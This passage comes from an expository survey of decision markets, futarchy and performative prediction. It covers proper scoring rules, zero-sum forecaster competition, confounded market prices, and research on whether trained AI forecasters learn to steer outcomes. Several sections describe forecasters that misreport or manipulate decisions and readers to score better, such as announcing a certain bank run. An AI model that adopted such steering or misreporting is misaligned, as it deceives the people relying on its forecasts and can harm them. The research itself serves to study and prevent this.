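One remedy is for the decision maker to choose at random now and then. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, take any strictly proper scoring rule and divide each score by the probability that the decision maker gave to the action it took. (Yiling Chen and Ian Kash also worked on the flu model in the previous section.)

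Suppose the council adopts the repair with the better forecast 99 percent of the time and the other repair 1 percent of the time. When it adopts the unlikely repair, it multiplies the expert's score by 100. The multiplier offsets the 1 percent chance, so the expert's expected total is the sum of the ordinary scores for both repairs. For an honest expert, that total is −0.693 − 0.562, or about −1.255, whichever repair the council favors. Reporting 20 percent for the first repair lowers it to about −1.478. The expert can still influence the decision but gains nothing from doing so.

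The method works only if every action has some chance of being chosen, and Chen and colleagues prove that no other scoring rule can avoid this requirement. If two experts disagree only about an action that the council will never take, no outcome can show which of them is right. Any given report therefore earns both the same expected pay, so the rule can't make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

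The council therefore sometimes has to adopt a repair it believes is worse. It also needs a large reserve. If it takes the unlikely action one time in a thousand, it must multiply that action's score by a thousand. Its worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average payment doesn't change, so a council that can bear the risk does best to make random choices as rarely as its budget allows.

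That might be acceptable for a levee, but Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. A hospital that promised to withhold lifesaving care from one patient in a thousand would probably break the promise, and a forecaster who expected this would have the same incentive as before. A similar problem arises when the forecaster is a neural network, because the rarer an action is, the more training data the network needs to learn anything from it.

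### Selling the expert a share in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, keep the decision maker's freedom to always take the best action and give up symmetry instead. They pay the expert according to how well things turn out for the decision maker.

In the levee example, the council could offer the expert 1,000 shares that each pay $1 if the levee holds. The price rises steadily, from almost nothing for the first share to $1 for the last. If the council adopts the first repair, a share is worth 50 cents to the expert, who buys 500 for $125 and expects $250 back. If the council adopts the second repair, a share is worth 25 cents, and the expert buys 250 for about $31 and expects about $63 back. The expert expects a profit of $125 from the better repair and about $31 from the worse one, and so recommends the better one. The number of shares the expert buys also shows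 how likely the expert thinks the levee is to hold.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every scheme that rewards an honest recommendation in this setting amounts to giving or selling the expert shares. Such a scheme can strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended action, but not about the variance of the result or the chance of any particular outcome. Any reward for describing the outcomes correctly makes predictable actions more attractive to the expert. For example, suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action leads to one certain outcome. An honest expert paid by the quadratic score would expect 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

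The decision maker must also put a value on every outcome in advance, which is easy for a levee that either holds or fails but much harder for a national budget. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants to report or can report. When several experts take part, the scheme must also ban short selling, since a person who profits when the project fails would want the council to choose badly. This is a real drawback, because ordinary markets rely on short sellers to bring down prices that are too high.

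### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's own remedy keeps the symmetric score and needs at least two forecasters. Each forecaster is paid their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. The council considers only the most favorable forecast for each action, then takes the action with the best one.

If both experts are honest, the council adopts the first repair and both earn zero. If both instead lower their forecasts for the first repair to 20 percent, the council adopts the second. The second repair is easier to predict, but this raises both scores equally, so both experts still earn zero. Either expert could then do better by honestly forecasting 50 percent for the first repair. That forecast alone is enough to make the council adopt it, and the honest expert then beats the other by about 0.22 on average.

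Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If both experts claim that the second repair has a 60 percent chance, one of them can switch to the true 25 percent. The council still sees the other's 60 percent and adopts the second repair, and the honest expert outscores the other by about 0.25. Hudson's proof generalizes these two cases by showing that whenever the forecasts lead the council to the wrong action, some forecaster can gain by being honest. In equilibrium, the council therefore always takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth.

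A second theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must have the zero-sum form. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident and that designers of such a system must build them in deliberately.

The basic version gives the forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the council doesn't take, although the rival can exploit a very large error about them. If the council is willing to choose randomly among a few acceptable actions, the forecasters also have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those. Unlike Chen and colleagues' scheme, this approach never requires the council to risk an action it considers disastrous.

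The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, an expert can gain by lying. Suppose one expert knows the probabilities and the other wrongly believes that the second repair has only a 2 percent chance. If both are honest, the council adopts the first repair, on which they agree, and the better-informed expert earns nothing. By claiming 51 percent for the second repair, that expert can get the council to adopt it. The claim is badly wrong, but the rival's forecast is worse, so the better-informed expert wins by about 0.29 on average. Competition removes the advantage of choosing a predictable action, but experts can still gain, as the solar trader could, by choosing the action about which their rival is most mistaken.

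Hudson tested the zero-sum score in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences favored actions that looked good according to the forecasts. Hudson then trained another network to make the forecasts, and deliberately let the training algorithm account for how each forecast would affect the decision, so that the network could learn to manipulate it.

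The network trained on an ordinary score learned to manipulate. It became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. With the zero-sum score, both measures of accuracy kept improving, and so did the decision maker's results.

In one zero-sum version, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The two scores were always equal, so steering the decision could not change the difference between them, and the network could gain only by becoming more accurate. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. Both versions worked about equally well when used from the start.

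Hudson also started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as much as hiding the forecast's effect on the decision from the training algorithm. Competition between two differing forecasts reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate competitor then gains if the decision maker takes the action that reveals its advantage. The results are encouraging for a toy problem, but both competitors came from the same network and had nearly the same information, so the simulation doesn't test competition between forecasters who know very different things.

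### Two coins

The remedies so far aim to make forecasters report what they believe. But prices in a decision market estimate what will happen *given that* the council takes an action, which can differ from what the action would cause. If the council tends to open the spillway when it has private warnings of heavy rain, an honest trader should expect more floods on weekends when the spillway is open, even though opening it prevents some. The 2015 essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the general point that such prices reflect correlation and could lead a futarchy to choose wrongly.

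The blogger Dynomight revived the argument in 2025 with an example that Hanson quotes in detail in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, and there is a 59 percent chance that side is heads. A contract on each coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. When trading ends, the organizer flips only the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Twenty-four hours before trading ends, everyone learns which side coin B always lands on.

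Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay much more for a contract on coin B. If B is the always-heads coin, the contract's price will rise, the organizer will flip B, and someone who paid 90 cents will make 10 cents. If B is the always-tails coin, the price will fall, the organizer will flip A, and the buyer will get a refund. The buyer therefore can't lose money at any price below $1. Even with a 10 percent chance that the organizer would flip the wrong coin, the contract would be worth about 93 cents.

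Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, turned this thought experiment into a real market. The Manifold newsletter reports that coin B rose to 90 percent. Another user opened more markets tied to both coins to try to close the gap, but it remained.

The wrong prices did no damage in that market, because everyone knew the truth about coin B before the organizer had to choose. Dynomight acknowledged this and proposed a harder version. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading, a 2 reveals whether coin B always lands heads, and any other number does nothing. Trading is equally likely to end before or after the reveal. If trading ends first, the organizer flips coin B because it has the higher price, and it lands heads 59 percent of the time. If the reveal comes first, the organizer flips coin B only if it always lands heads. Coin B therefore lands heads in about 74 percent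 of the cases in which the organizer flips it, so a contract on it should sell for about 74 cents, above coin A's 60.

The organizer will then often flip the worse coin. In this example the loss is only one percentage point, but it could easily be larger. A trick coin with a 45 percent chance of being the always-heads kind would still sell for about 62 cents, more than coin A.

The Manifold article argues that the setup is artificial, because in real decisions nobody knows the exact odds and the crucial fact seldom becomes public between the trading and the choice. It compares the example to gerrymandering, which is a serious flaw in elections but not a reason to abolish them. It also reports a more favorable test, in which Manifold's traders played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, the traders bet on whether each move would lead to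 an overall win, and they played the move with the highest price. They won 4–3, which is weak evidence for futarchy because someone choosing moves at random would win such a match about half the time.

### Keeping the decision in step with the prices

Hanson agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices and that it would be a mistake to act on them naively. He traces the bias to decisions made using information that arrives after traders have set the prices. If a decision depends only on information already reflected in the prices, the choice of action reveals nothing new.

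In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson illustrates the problem with a board that may dismiss a chief executive. In a simpler version with two scenarios, there is a 60 percent chance that the company would be worth 60 without the executive and 40 with them, and a 40 percent chance that it would be worth 90 without them and 100 with them. Dismissal gives the higher average value, 72 versus 64. But if traders expect the board to find out which scenario is true and act on it, they will price the company at 60 if the board dismisses the executive and at 100 if it doesn't. Someone who compared only these prices would keep the executive. Hanson designed his own version as a worst case and found that most other relationships between the company's value with and without the executive didn't give the worse choice the higher price.

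Hanson proposes several precautions. People who know what the decision maker knows should be able to trade, so that the price reflects their information. The decision maker should announce the timing of the decision just beforehand, so that traders needn't worry about later news. Better still, the prices should determine the decision directly. When nobody knows in advance when to decide, he would hold a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In the coin example, if the truth about coin B were certain to come out the next day, waiting would be worth about 84 cents, more than flipping either coin now.

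These precautions work fairly well for the coin markets. But allowing insiders to trade brings back the manipulation problems of the previous section, because insiders can also have a stake in the decision.

Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting 5 percent of the proposals that a market would otherwise have approved. This avoids adopting bad proposals at random, and he thinks it should produce good estimates of what happens without a proposal. A reader objected that the contracts would have to depend specifically on a random rejection. A simple calculation supports the objection. If a market approves half of all proposals and then randomly rejects 5 percent of those, random rejections make up less than 5 percent of all rejections, so a contract that covers every rejection would mostly reflect the ordinary ones.

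### Correlations that traders create themselves

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that letting prices decide doesn't remove the bias, because traders can produce a misleading correlation without any outside source. In its main example, a government considers spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would leave the country slightly worse off. Suppose traders believe that a market would approve something so wasteful only when the economy is strong. They will then expect high welfare if the bull is approved and low welfare if it is rejected. The "approve" price is therefore higher, and the government builds the bull.

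The same reasoning can block a useful policy. A stimulus package might soften a coming recession, but if traders take its approval as a sign that others expect a recession, the "approve" price falls. In both cases, a trader who priced only the policy's effect would expect to lose money. The essay argues that the bias is greatest when information about the economy is uncertain and scattered among many people, which is also when a market should be most useful.

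Such a belief might not last as long as the essay suggests. Suppose everyone knows that welfare will be 70 with the bull and 71 without it, but "reject" contracts trade at 60 because people associate rejection with hard times. A rich enough trader could buy them until their price passed 70. The government would then reject the bull, and contracts bought for 60 to 70 would pay 71. The belief is more likely to last when nobody knows the state of the economy, because the same trader might then end up with contracts that pay 50, and couldn't offset the risk in the "approve" market, where the government would cancel all the bets. So the argument is strongest for policies with small effects on a large and uncertain quantity such as national welfare, and much weaker for a decision like the levee repair, where the action largely determines the result.

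The real-world evidence is limited, as the essay acknowledges. It cites a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of internal markets at Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. The essay attributes this to employees taking a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had merit. But Ford later told the researchers that some of the features had never gone to customers, and that it may have cancelled those bets rather than settling them at zero. That could account for some of the apparent optimism.

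### Counting only the random decisions

Occasional random decisions do little to weaken a belief like the one about the bull. If a market approves a policy 90 percent of the time when the economy is strong, deciding 5 percent of cases by coin flip lowers that figure only to 88 percent by the essay's formula, so approval is still nearly as good evidence about the economy.

A more radical scheme appears in the discussion under *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, an essay defending Hanson's proposal. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, recommends the action that predicts the best results, whether or not it causes them.) The decision maker would cancel all bets 99.9 percent of the time. Otherwise, it would choose an action at random, without looking at the prices, and settle the bets on that action. A random choice carries no information about the economy or other conditions, so traders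 would have to price what the action itself causes. The decision maker could then use those prices to choose an action whenever it had cancelled the bets.

If only random decisions settle the bets, a trader who cares only about winning them has no reason to consider how the decision maker behaves the rest of the time. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* therefore goes too far in replying that any price people act on must go back to reflecting correlations. Its objection about traders with an outside stake is more convincing. In its example, a government chooses between two contractors, Pork, Inc. and a better but poorer rival. The government decides at random 1 percent of the time. Otherwise it cancels the bets and hires the contractor with the higher market price in 80 percent of cases.

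Pork can bid up its own price and will probably get its money back, because its bets count only when a random decision chooses Pork, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. Bidding up the price wins it the contract in about 79 percent of cases. If the contract is worth $1 million to Pork, the company could put about $158 million into the market and still break even, assuming it would lose the whole sum whenever the bets counted. Other traders could profit by betting against Pork, but their bets would also pay out only in that 0.5 percent of cases.

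A participant in the discussion of the defense also pointed out that cancelling bets 99.9 percent of the time cuts traders' expected gains by 99.9 percent. A decision maker with many questions could reduce the cost of tying up money by opening a thousand markets at once and announcing that only one, chosen at random, will count. Traders could then use the same dollar in all of them. But the expected profit from correcting any one price, and the expected cost of distorting it, would still be a thousandth of what they are in an ordinary market. To restore the ordinary incentives, the decision maker would have to make each bet that counts a thousand times larger. Chen and colleagues' scoring rule applies the same multiplier by dividing the payment by the probability of the action.

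### Proposals written to win

Some cryptocurrency projects already govern themselves with decision markets. The markets estimate what the project's token will be worth if a proposal passes and if it fails, and the project adopts the proposal if the "pass" price is higher. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* accepts that the method may suit such projects. A token's value depends largely on what people think of it, so a proposal may really raise that value by signaling confidence.

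*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* finds a different weakness in these markets. The person who writes a proposal also sets its terms, and can choose ones that push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without adding a matching amount of value for the token's holders. Even if traders price both contracts correctly under those terms, the holders can end up worse off than the price comparison suggests. Remedies include having reviewers screen proposals before trading starts and penalizing abusive ones, but these require someone to judge what counts as abuse. The paper therefore concludes that these markets can't yet be secure, open to every proposer and fully automatic all at once.

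## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A decision market requires a separate forecast for each action, which suits a council with a short list of options. Nobody can list all the possible reactions to a newspaper forecast, because it reaches thousands of people who each react in their own way. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

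Write f(p) for the true probability of a run once the newspaper has published the forecast p. In the example, this response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes 50 percent, the true probability becomes 47.6 percent, and if it publishes 70 percent, the true probability becomes 71.8 percent. A forecast stays correct after publication only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p. This bank has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent, and the newspaper could honestly publish any of the three.

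Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people's reactions could falsify them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes how Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, answered him in 1954 by proving that accurate forecasts exist even when people react. In the case of a single probability, f(p) is the chance of the event when the forecast is p, so a forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, the graph of f must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere if f has no jumps. The river town has no accurate forecast because its flood risk jumps when the forecast passes 25 percent.

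Even when an honest forecast exists, the forecaster may get a better expected score by publishing a different one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have fitted the resulting outcomes better. Under a strictly proper score, this makes it a fixed point. A forecast is performatively optimal if it gets the best expected score when each forecast is scored on the outcomes that publishing it would produce.

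In the bank example, these are far apart. Under squared error, an honest forecast of 10 or 90 percent has an expected error of 0.09. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the true probability becomes 94.6 percent and the expected error falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. A forecaster that uses f only to minimize its expected error will therefore announce that a run is certain, even though a forecast of 10 percent would have given the bank a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

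### Why exaggeration pays

A simpler response function shows where the gain comes from. Suppose

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7),

so the only fixed point is 70 percent, and each point of exaggeration moves the true probability by a fifth of a point. The expected squared error is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.6p² − 0.92p + 0.56,

which is lowest at p = 0.92/1.2, or about 0.767. After that report the true probability is about 0.713. The exaggeration adds about 0.0028 to the error, but the event has become a little easier to predict, which takes off about 0.0055. The total falls from 0.2100 to 0.2073.

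The incentive to misreport grows quickly with the forecast's influence. If each point of exaggeration raised the true probability by 0.375 points instead of 0.2, the best report would be 100 percent, with a true probability of only 81 percent. If each point of exaggeration instead lowered the true probability by 0.2 points, the forecaster would understate the chance at 67.1 percent to raise it to 70.6 percent.

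Unlike the levee expert's lie, this one can be detected, because events given a 76.7 percent chance happen only 71.3 percent of the time. Readers with a long record of the forecasts could learn to discount them. But that would change how they respond to each number, which would give the forecaster a new f to exploit.

Other proper scores create the same incentive. Let G(q) be the score an honest forecaster expects when the true probability is q. As Gneiting and Raftery showed, G is convex for any proper score, so a forecaster generally gains by pushing the world toward one end of the curve. When the forecaster raises its report p slightly, its expected score changes at the rate

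G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

The term with f(p) − p pulls the report toward the truth. The other term is the gain from moving the truth, where f′(p) is how far the truth moves as the report changes and G′(p) is how much each unit of that movement adds to the score. At a fixed point the pull toward the truth is zero, so the forecaster can score better by moving away unless the gain is also zero. That happens only if changing the forecast slightly has no effect there or if G is flat there, which for the quadratic score is true only at 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this has probability zero if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution. The best-scoring report is therefore almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of 0 or 100 percent.

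### How large the error can be

At the best-scoring report the two terms usually cancel, so the gap between report and truth is f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p). Oesterheld and colleagues generalize this to show that the gap is at most L_f L_G / γ, where L_f is the most the true probability can move per unit change in the report, L_G is the steepest slope of G, and γ is its smallest curvature. This bound is larger when the report strongly influences the true probability or when the score differs greatly between outcomes. It is smaller when G is more sharply curved, because misreporting then lowers the expected score more.

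For a single probability under the quadratic score, L_G is 1 and γ is 2, so the error is at most half of L_f. With an influence of 0.2, this bound is 10 percentage points. The error in the example above was only 5.3 points. If the fixed point were at 87.5 percent, though, the forecaster would report 100 percent and the truth would be 90 percent. That error is the full 10 points, so the bound can't be improved. Under the logarithmic score, the largest error for the same influence is about 4.5 points.

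With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing G(q) = e^(kq). The slope of this curve divided by its curvature is 1/k everywhere, so the error is at most L_f/k. For an influence L_f of 0.2 and an error of at most one point, k must be 20. But the penalty for a small misreport is then about 22,000 times as large near 75 percent as near 25 percent. Training a network on such a score would strongly correct its errors at high probabilities and barely correct those at low ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that it worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

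With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. G is then a surface, and honest reports along any one of its contour lines all earn the same score. If the forecaster shifts its report along a contour line and this moves the true probabilities toward higher G, it can gain more than it loses by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a response for any proper score, and when the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it.

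They also simulated five-outcome forecasts under the quadratic score with 1,000 random linear response functions, 948 of which they could solve in the time allowed. The average gap between the best-scoring report and the truth was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases, it was about 10 points or more. Random response functions are weak evidence of how real readers behave, but these results show that the effect isn't always negligible.

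### Retraining on what happened

These results all concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence. Suppose instead that someone publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, publishes that frequency as the next forecast, and repeats. In the linear example, a first forecast of 50 percent leads to a true probability of 66 percent. Forecasting 66 percent then leads to 69.2 percent, and forecasting 69.2 percent leads to 69.8 percent. With enough data in each round, the forecasts approach the honest answer of 70 percent.

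Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that when the response is linear and doesn't change over time, we can calculate where the forecasts will settle from the first two steps. Those steps were 16 and 3.2 points, so the influence is 3.2/16, or 0.2. The forecasts will move 16/(1 − 0.2) = 20 points in all, from 50 to 70.

Gradient descent on observed outcomes also reaches a fixed point, but in smaller steps. As Demski pointed out, it treats each outcome as given. Its average correction therefore includes the term that moves the forecast toward the true probability, G″(p)(f(p) − p), but omits the gain in score from influencing the outcome. For the usual scores, the remaining term is zero only at a fixed point. This doesn't settle whether a trained network behaves this way or like the score maximizer. Oesterheld and colleagues find something similar in a model of prediction markets.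 If every trader is small, none can gain much by influencing the outcome, and the price settles near a fixed point.

Retraining doesn't always settle on one forecast. In the river town, it would alternate forever between 30 and 5 percent. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast its gradient can change. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions isn't met. For one probability under squared error, γ equals β, so a one-point change in the forecast must move the true probability by less than one point.

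A better algorithm might find a stable point where retraining can't. This is easy for a single probability with a smooth response, but a model with many parameters has to make many linked forecasts stable at once. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that just past the convergence threshold, finding a stable point becomes as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. The result holds even for squared error and a linear response.

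Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster randomize. They consider "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If such an algorithm picks at random among the models it has produced, the mixture is close to stable, however people respond. The river office could announce 25 percent on four weekends in five and slightly more on the fifth. The flood risk would be 30 percent on the first four and 5 percent on the fifth, which averages exactly 25, so no single forecast would have fitted those outcomes better.

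### Stable forecasts of bad outcomes

The river office's new forecasts look very accurate, but the town still floods on a quarter of weekends. If the office always announced slightly more than 25 percent, the spillway would open every time and the risk would stay at 5 percent. This would also cut the office's expected squared error from 0.19 to about 0.09. A town that rarely floods is easy to predict, so here a forecaster that maximizes its score does more good than an honest one. At the bank, however, maximizing the score leads the forecaster to announce a run.

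Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however the outcome responds to them, but also constructs a case in which they are the worst available. In this case, the event's true probability is always one percentage point closer to 50 percent than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50 percent makes it 51 percent. Calibrated forecasts mix 50 percent with something just above it, and their squared error is about 0.25, no better than when predicting a coin toss. A forecast of 0 or 100 percent would make the event almost perfectly predictable, with a squared error of 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can also converge to the model with the highest loss.

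When there are several fixed points, accuracy may not distinguish a good one from a bad one. The bank's fixed points at 10 and 90 percent have the same squared error. Retraining moves away from the third, at 60 percent, where a one-point change in the forecast changes the true probability of failure by more than a point, and settles at 10 or 90. If the newspaper starts at 50 percent, its forecasts fall to 10 and the bank probably survives. If it starts at 70, they rise to 90 and the bank probably fails. In both cases the newspaper ends up with an honest forecast and a good record. A gloomy medical forecast that leads doctors to withhold treatment can confirm itself in the same way.

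Oesterheld and colleagues still think retraining is the safer method, because the fixed point it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting value and doesn't serve a goal of the forecaster's. They suggest using such a system only where there is only one fixed point and it is desirable. This is sensible, but it requires knowing f fairly well, and their model assumes that the person asking for the forecast doesn't know it.

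### Paying for honesty in other ways

Since the incentive to exaggerate comes from the reward for a predictable world, one remedy is to remove that reward. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose estimating the gap (p − f(p))² and scoring only that. If n cases receive the same forecast p and the event happens in a fraction r of them, the penalty is

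(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for the chance variation in r, so on average the penalty equals the squared gap. In the linear example, the forecaster therefore does best by reporting 70 percent. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each forecast, so it can't be used for one-off events. Every fixed point also scores equally well, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the bank's good fixed point to its bad one.

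Chan (2022) suggests audits in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Suppose an auditor is more likely to catch a misreport the further it lies from the true probability, so that the expected fine is K/2 times the squared gap. In one of Chan's models, publishing a forecast pulls the true probability part of the way toward it, as in the linear example. Without a fine, the forecaster reports 76.7 percent. With K = 2 it reports 72.5 percent, and with K = 20 about 70.4 percent. No finite fine brings the report down to 70 percent, because the gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size and the fine is proportional to its square, so the gain exceeds the fine when the exaggeration is small enough.

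Chan therefore drops the score and pays the forecaster a fixed amount, minus any fines. Only the audit can then change the forecaster's pay, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. But Chan acknowledges that such an audit requires some knowledge of the right answer, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A fixed salary also gives the forecaster little reason to find out the probability if that takes work.

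Another weakness of the audit is that it compares the forecast with the probability before publication. In the linear example, that probability is also the fixed point. In Chan's second model, however, confident forecasts make the result less certain, as when a front-runner's supporters see a lopsided forecast and stay home. If the front-runner has a 90 percent chance beforehand, publishing that figure lowers the chance to about 64 percent. The forecaster passes the audit even though the forecast is about 26 points too high once voters have read it.

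## Whether ordinary training produces a forecaster that steers

To get its best score by announcing a bank run, the newspaper's forecaster had to know how depositors would react and choose its report accordingly. Most forecasting networks learn by gradient descent, and Demski's argument about correcting one case at a time suggests that gradient descent does not reward a network for making the world easier to predict. But the argument does not rule out several other ways a forecaster could end up steering.

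### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski explored them in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story in the *Partial Agency* series about a machine that answers questions about the future. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, forum user John_Maxwell (2019) replied that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling forecasts by default, and offered a prize for a good argument that something would go wrong.

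Demski answered that "going wrong" could mean several things. The machine might answer one question badly because this makes later questions easier, even if no part of it plans ahead. When several answers would each come true once announced, it might pick the one with the lowest expected error. It might also drift into self-fulfilling answers without picking them for their scores. Such answers could upset arrangements that depend on shared expectations, such as money, which keeps its value because everyone expects it to. Or the machine might manipulate people toward a goal unrelated to prediction.

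This drift can happen without the machine searching for ways to influence anyone. Demski describes a user who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and then tends to do it. Suppose the user, left alone, would choose coffee over tea on 60 percent of mornings, but follows the machine's best guess half the time. The machine guesses coffee, and the share of coffee mornings rises to 80 percent. Because the machine now has a better record, the user follows it on 80 percent of mornings, and the share rises to 92 percent. Each forecast was a reasonable guess from past data, but the machine and user together have made the user's behavior much more regular. Demski adds that a machine able to anticipate this process might jump straight to its end.

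John_Maxwell was optimistic because he thought the machine has no special knowledge of itself. While it is still working out a forecast, that forecast isn't yet available to it, and it has no more access to its own code than a person has to their own neurons. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He argued that training tends to favor simple networks, and that a network that needs a model of its own behavior could save space by reusing the machinery that already produces its forecasts, in effect recognizing itself. A third participant, Lukas Finnveden, thought the training data mattered more. If the data include outcomes that the machine's forecasts affected, a network that finds self-consistent forecasts will have a lower loss, so training should favor it. If developers train the machine only on data it couldn't have affected and then freeze it, it probably won't look for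 self-consistent forecasts.

Self-knowledge turned out to matter less than it seemed in this exchange. John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes operators who keep asking the machine the same question. Each time, the machine gets data on its previous answer and how people responded, so its answer changes until it reaches one that remains correct after people respond to it. Two machines that receive each other's forecasts could do the same thing even if neither is self-aware. A machine might also work by revising a story about the future until it is consistent. If the story includes another predictor that has always been right, the revisions may continue until that predictor's forecast matches the events that follow it.

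The follow-up suggests asking for a forecast of what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast, and then for forecasts of what would happen after particular actions. The first kind can't steer anyone if the machine answers the question as asked. But it leaves out the effect of publishing, so a share price forecast that assumes nobody reads it will be wrong once traders read it. The second kind brings back the problem that only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored.

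### Picking the easiest future

A forecaster may have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from. *Predictors as agents* describes an AI laboratory where Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and checks the laboratory's forecaster to see what she will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumors about her, which leads her to denounce him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she does. The essay originally argued that a powerful forecaster would choose whichever future was simpler to predict, and that the simplest of a very large set of such futures might be terrible.

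The author later withdrew the argument. If the forecaster generates the denunciation 70 percent of the time and the reconciliation 30 percent, and people act on whatever it generates, the new training data will contain the two in the same proportions. Training will help the forecaster predict each future more accurately, but won't make it generate the reconciliation more often, even if reconciliations are much easier to predict in detail. The author still expected some drift toward futures that are simple for the forecaster to learn.

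A commenter under the essay noted that the original argument does hold for a different kind of training. If developers try out many networks with random weights in the world and keep the one with the lowest error, they will keep one that always brings about the future that is easier to predict. This happens because each network's error depends partly on how its own forecasts affected events.

Hudson lists four ways in which a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even though nobody deliberately trains it to:

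- The network searches over possible reports and picks the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among forecasters, such as a training method that copies the best performers, or competition between companies.
- The network learns only from historical data, but behaves differently once it is in use and its forecasts can affect the outcome.
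- Developers produce powerful forecasters by some method that doesn't update them with gradients, so that Demski's argument no longer applies.

Using gradients doesn't rule out steering either, because the result depends on what the gradient measures. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson compare two methods. The first is the gradient descent on observed outcomes described earlier, which settles on honest fixed points. The second, common in reinforcement learning, tries different reports and makes the ones that scored well more likely, so it credits each report with the outcome that followed. The same happens if a network learns the average score of each possible report and the system publishes the report with the best average.

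Trial and error may need a lot of data to find the advantage of steering. In the linear example from the previous section, exaggerating gains so little that it would take roughly 50,000 published forecasts of each kind to tell the best-scoring report from the honest one by their average errors. In the bank example, announcing that a run is certain gains much more, so about 340 of each would be enough. A forecaster with only a little influence over each outcome may therefore never discover the advantage this way, but one whose readers react strongly could discover it fairly soon.

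### An early experiment

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners would discover such an advantage. They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve the score, revealed if the learning method would tend to find that behavior, and hidden if it is present but not revealed. Their title refers to incentives for a learner to change its own future data.

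In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each drawn from a distribution centered on zero. The score is squared error, so the best forecast of each number is 0. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, forecasting just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the current expected error and can reduce the next step's by 1.

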